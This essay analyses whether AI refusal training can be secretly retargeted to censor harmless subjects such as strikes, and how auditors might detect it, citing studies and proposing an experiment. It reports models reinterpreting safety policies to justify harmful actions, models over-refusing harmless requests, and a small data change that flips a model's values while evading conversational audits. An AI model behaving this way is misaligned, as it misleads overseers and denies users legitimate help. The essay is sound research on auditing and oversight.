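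The other steps imply that the procedure will run on any topic, but not that it will work equally well or easily on every topic. Kasliwal and colleagues got cleaner refusals for crime than for legal questions, while Zhu and colleagues found Harry Potter at least as easy to remove as biosecurity. The most promising reply to the argument concerns these differences between topics.

### Making refusal depend on the model's own judgement

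A model learns a good deal about danger from pretraining, before anyone trains it to refuse. Suppose a developer could build a model that refuses a request *x* only when

*H*(*x*) > *θ*

where *H* is how strongly the model's activations represent the request as harmful and *θ* is a threshold. If *θ* is 0.5, a request to make a virus more transmissible with *H* = 0.9 gets a refusal, and a request about organising a strike with *H* = 0.1 gets an answer. The trainer can no longer attach refusal directly to strikes.

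A censor would have to do one of two things. The first is to raise *H* for strikes above 0.5, so that the model comes to represent strikes as harmful. The second is to build another route to refusal, so that the model refuses when

*H*(*x*) > *θ* or *T*(*x*) > *τ*

where *T* measures how strongly the request concerns strikes and *τ* is a second threshold.

Changing *H* should have effects beyond refusal. A model that represents strikes as harmful might rate a picket line as a safety risk, or label an ordinary news report about a strike as dangerous content. An auditor could look for these errors without access to the model's weights. The change might also take a lot of data, because the model learned its idea of danger from far more text than any refusal set contains.

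But a trainer can change *H*. HARC, the method that couples harmfulness and refusal, already raises the harmfulness signal on whatever requests its training data marks as harmful. If a trainer marked requests about strikes as harmful, the same formula would raise their signal too. So the existing method closest to this proposal also relies on labels to determine which requests count as harmful.

The second route looks easier, because CAST, the conditional steering method, adds this kind of test to a finished model without retraining it. The developers of censored models may already use something similar, since Frank's political and safety directions were almost at right angles in several models, though that is only suggestive.

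A second route would leave a trace, because the model would refuse requests that it does not represent as harmful. An auditor with the weights could collect such refusals, but would also have to check whether they cluster on one subject, because Zhao and colleagues found the same trace in ordinary over-refusal. If a model wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests on most subjects, a sample of 1,000 requests on each would produce about 30 refusals per subject, and a subject with 900 would stand out. The audit fails if nobody samples the subject, if the model gives slanted answers instead of refusing, or if the censor uses a filter outside the model.

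### What a small amount of conflicting data can do

The closest evidence on how easily a trainer could redirect a model, and how visible the change would be, comes from a study of motives rather than refusals. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined a stage in which developers continue a model's pretraining on documents about how it should behave. They invented a dispatcher's job in which the model chooses a ship's crew for a trading run. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when the permitted crew costs more, and another described dispatchers who simply maximise profit.

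The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive pointed to the same crew. On new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model trained on this mixture followed the charter 13% of the time.

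In ordinary conversation the two models were hard to tell apart. Their responses showed about the same knowledge of the charter and were about equally likely to state a preference for following rules over making money. An auditor would have found the change by giving the models tasks in which following rules conflicted with making money, but not by asking about their values.

These numbers may not apply to danger. The researchers chose a fictional world so that pretraining knowledge wouldn't interfere, but a model's idea of danger comes from pretraining and could be harder to override. Also, the 98% of examples that fitted both motives did not counteract the other 2%. Still, the result suggests that a value instilled with a great deal of text may not take a great deal to reverse.

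### An experiment that would measure the difference

Several studies have trained models to refuse both dangerous and harmless subjects, but the models were not equally likely to refuse both at the start. Kasliwal and colleagues' Llama model, for example, already refused far more crime prompts than legal ones before they edited it. A fair comparison needs a model that follows instructions but has had no refusal training.

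Researchers could train four copies of such a model, each to refuse one subject. Two subjects would be dangerous (pathogen enhancement and tax fraud) and two harmless (beekeeping and labour strikes). Pathogen enhancement and beekeeping have distinctive vocabularies, while tax fraud and labour strikes share theirs with everyday discussion of money and work. Every training set would also include related harmless subjects that the model should still answer questions about: general virology, wasps, lawful tax planning and pay negotiations. No one would need to write a dangerous answer, because refusal training requires only the requests.

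For each subject *t*, let *N*(*t*) be the smallest number of training refusals after which the model declines 90% of new requests on it. The relative cost of repurposing is then

*C* = *N*(harmless subject) / *N*(dangerous subject)

If teaching a model to refuse took 100 examples for pathogen enhancement and 120 for beekeeping, *C* would be 1.2, and danger would make almost no difference to the number of examples needed. With 500 test requests per subject, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. Results also vary between training runs, so each run would need repeating with different random starting conditions.

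The researchers would measure two other things at the same time.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Result that would suggest a tie to danger |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | Train on 10 to 3,000 refusals and find *N*(*t*) | *C* is well above 1 at both levels of distinctiveness |
| Spread | Count new refusals on neighbouring and unrelated subjects | Harmless subjects spread much further than dangerous ones |
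| Detectability | Ask auditors who don't know the subject to pick out the altered models and name it | Auditors find harmless targets more often than dangerous ones |

The auditors should work in three groups, one with only a chat window, one with the altered model's weights, and one with the weights of both the altered model and the original. If only the third group could identify a censored model, most outside auditors would miss it, since companies seldom release the original.

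Researchers should then repeat the whole experiment on a model built to refuse only through its judgement of harm. This time, a separate team playing the censor should be free to use any method, including an added condition like CAST's, and the researchers should record which working method takes the least effort. If retraining the model to refuse beekeeping questions took 1,500 examples, but a condition computed from 200 prompts worked just as well, the 1,500 figure would be a poor measure of security. The design might still help against someone who can only submit fine-tuning data.

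### Training on policies and reasons

In deliberative alignment, written rules define what the model should refuse. Ball and Hackemann point out that this makes the target easier to change, because a provider can edit the rules without collecting new human preferences. But an outsider can read a page of rules much more easily than 40,000 labelled requests, provided the company publishes the rules it actually used.

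Written reasons might tie refusal more closely to danger than rules do. If a model learns to refuse pathogen enhancement because it could start an epidemic, that reason doesn't apply to a strike. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied how much difference the reasons make. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on documents that discuss and explain the developer's specification.

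In the simplest experiment, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were trained on documents that gave different reasons for preferring cream cheese to Brie. One set attributed the preference to valuing affordability, and the other to a fondness for American culture. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

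Reasons can therefore control how far and in which direction a lesson spreads, as a developer of hazard-specific refusal needs. But the researchers could swap one reason for another without changing the fine-tuning data. A censor could do the same, for instance with documents saying that strikes threaten public order. An auditor who inspected only the refusal examples would find nothing unusual.

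Giving reasons for rules also helped models apply them as intended. Some of the models in Li, Wichers and colleagues' study reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harmful actions. One Qwen model did this 20% of the time after training on bare rules, 12% when the rules came with more detailed subrules, and 2% when they came with explanations. A false reason might work less well than a true one, because it would conflict with what the model has learned about the world. Neither the cheese experiment nor the safety experiments tested this, and a test would be a useful addition to the comparison of pathogens and strikes.

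Baines and colleagues give reason to doubt that explanations alone would keep a model to its rules. When fine-tuning demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read the charter. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

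### A classifier that reads its rules

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put a separate classifier in front of it. Conventional safety classifiers learn from thousands of labelled examples, so changing their target means collecting new ones. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that instead take a written policy and a piece of text, reason about them, and output whether the text falls under the policy. Anyone can download the models and supply their own policy. OpenAI's examples include finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and reviews that are likely fake on a product-review site.

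This method is the easiest to repurpose of those considered here. The developer can replace a paragraph about pathogens with one about strikes and doesn't need to retrain the classifier. Only the text the classifier receives ties it to danger.

It isn't equally accurate for every policy, though. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and OpenAI's internal version scored 52.2% on a test that gave them several policies at once and required a correct answer on all of them. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher, since a classifier that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would be right on all five only 0.86⁵ ≈ 47% of the time. OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, so a developer worried about a serious hazard has a reason to build a dedicated one, which would take longer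 to redirect to another topic.

OpenAI combines the two for biology. Small, fast classifiers first pick out content on the subject, and the reasoning model then checks whether it breaks the detailed policy. The first stage detects a topic, and the second is meant to detect a hazard within it. Most of the refusal methods were never tested on that distinction. Developers can also read the reasoning model's explanation of why it flagged a text, although OpenAI warns that this can include invented content that doesn't match the policy.

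### What the new Model Spec ties down

The October 2026 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec makes minimising harm one of its five values. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. This stated aim is close to hazard-specific refusal.

The Model Spec does not restrict OpenAI itself. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company writes the Spec, sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Mowshowitz notes that the Spec is still the only source of root-level instructions, which neither users nor developers can override. The new edition describes the purpose of these instructions with less emphasis on physical harm and more on exposing private information or breaking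 applicable laws. Mowshowitz thinks this change is bad, though most of the key elements remain.

The reference to law matters because illegal acts aren't always dangerous. In a country that has outlawed strikes, a rule against helping users break the law would cover a harmless leaflet calling for one. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. The document is therefore evidence of what the company wants its models to refuse, but not of whether their internal refusal mechanism depends on danger.

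### Why a fixed target has costs

Developers have good reasons to want to change what a model refuses over time. OpenAI recommends its rule-reading classifier for new or evolving harms, for which a company may have too few training examples. OpenAI also says it often launches products with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. If nobody could update what a model treats as dangerous, any mistakes it started with would remain. It might keep refusing questions about a safe medical procedure, or keep helping with a type of attack that nobody had described when it was trained.

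Preventing changes to what a model refuses would also conflict with another aim of safety work. Mowshowitz reports that, under the new Spec, models should support human oversight, correction and shutdown. A model that resisted any change to what it refuses would be harder to correct. It also couldn't reliably distinguish a safety team adding a new hazard from a censor adding a political topic, because both would supply training data and claim that the subject is harmful.

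The more useful goal may be to let authorised people change what a model is trained to refuse, but not in secret. A developer could publish each new category with its reasons, or require approval from someone outside the company. These rules would apply to people and would not change the training method.

### Policies, audits and a choice of models

Ball and Hackemann put more hope in institutional limits than in technical limits on what someone with the weights can do. Institutional limits determine who may do those things, who finds out and how users can respond. The two propose more transparency about training, better public tests for censorship and bias, competition between providers, and education for users and researchers. They don't want alignment research to stop, because unrestrained models would help criminals and terrorists.

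Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with a published policy. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described an earlier edition as covering all the reasons the company intends its models to refuse. If that list is complete, a refusal that fits none of the reasons is either an error or a sign of an undisclosed rule. In practice, the comparison is often unclear. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that set a specification's principles against each other, and found thousands of contradictions or ambiguities.

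Auditors can learn more if they see the training data and the model's internals. Ball and Hackemann suggest giving independent auditors this access, and note that the EU's AI Act already requires some disclosure to the authorities. Wang and Göksel want standard transparency reports and a way for users to appeal refusals, but they point out that retraining a large model to verify a company's account would cost too much. Where the provider won't cooperate, or the state is the censor, Ball and Hackemann would rely on tests that need only the model's answers. Most existing tests of this kind cover a few countries or subjects.

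Legal protection is also uneven. Ball and Hackemann think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering a company to censor its model, but might protect a company that chose to censor it.

They also discuss the view that the technical protection should be left weak on purpose, because jailbreaks serve as insurance against censorship, much as virtual private networks let people get around internet blocks. But the same jailbreaks also help someone who wants a weapon. Stopping them only for real hazards would require a method tied to actual danger, which current methods are not.

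Competition gives users a less risky way around a strange refusal, because they can ask another model. This works only if the models differ in what they refuse. A provider that wants to sell in a large, strict market may apply that market's rules everywhere to avoid maintaining separate versions. A government can also block the alternatives, as China has done with Western models.
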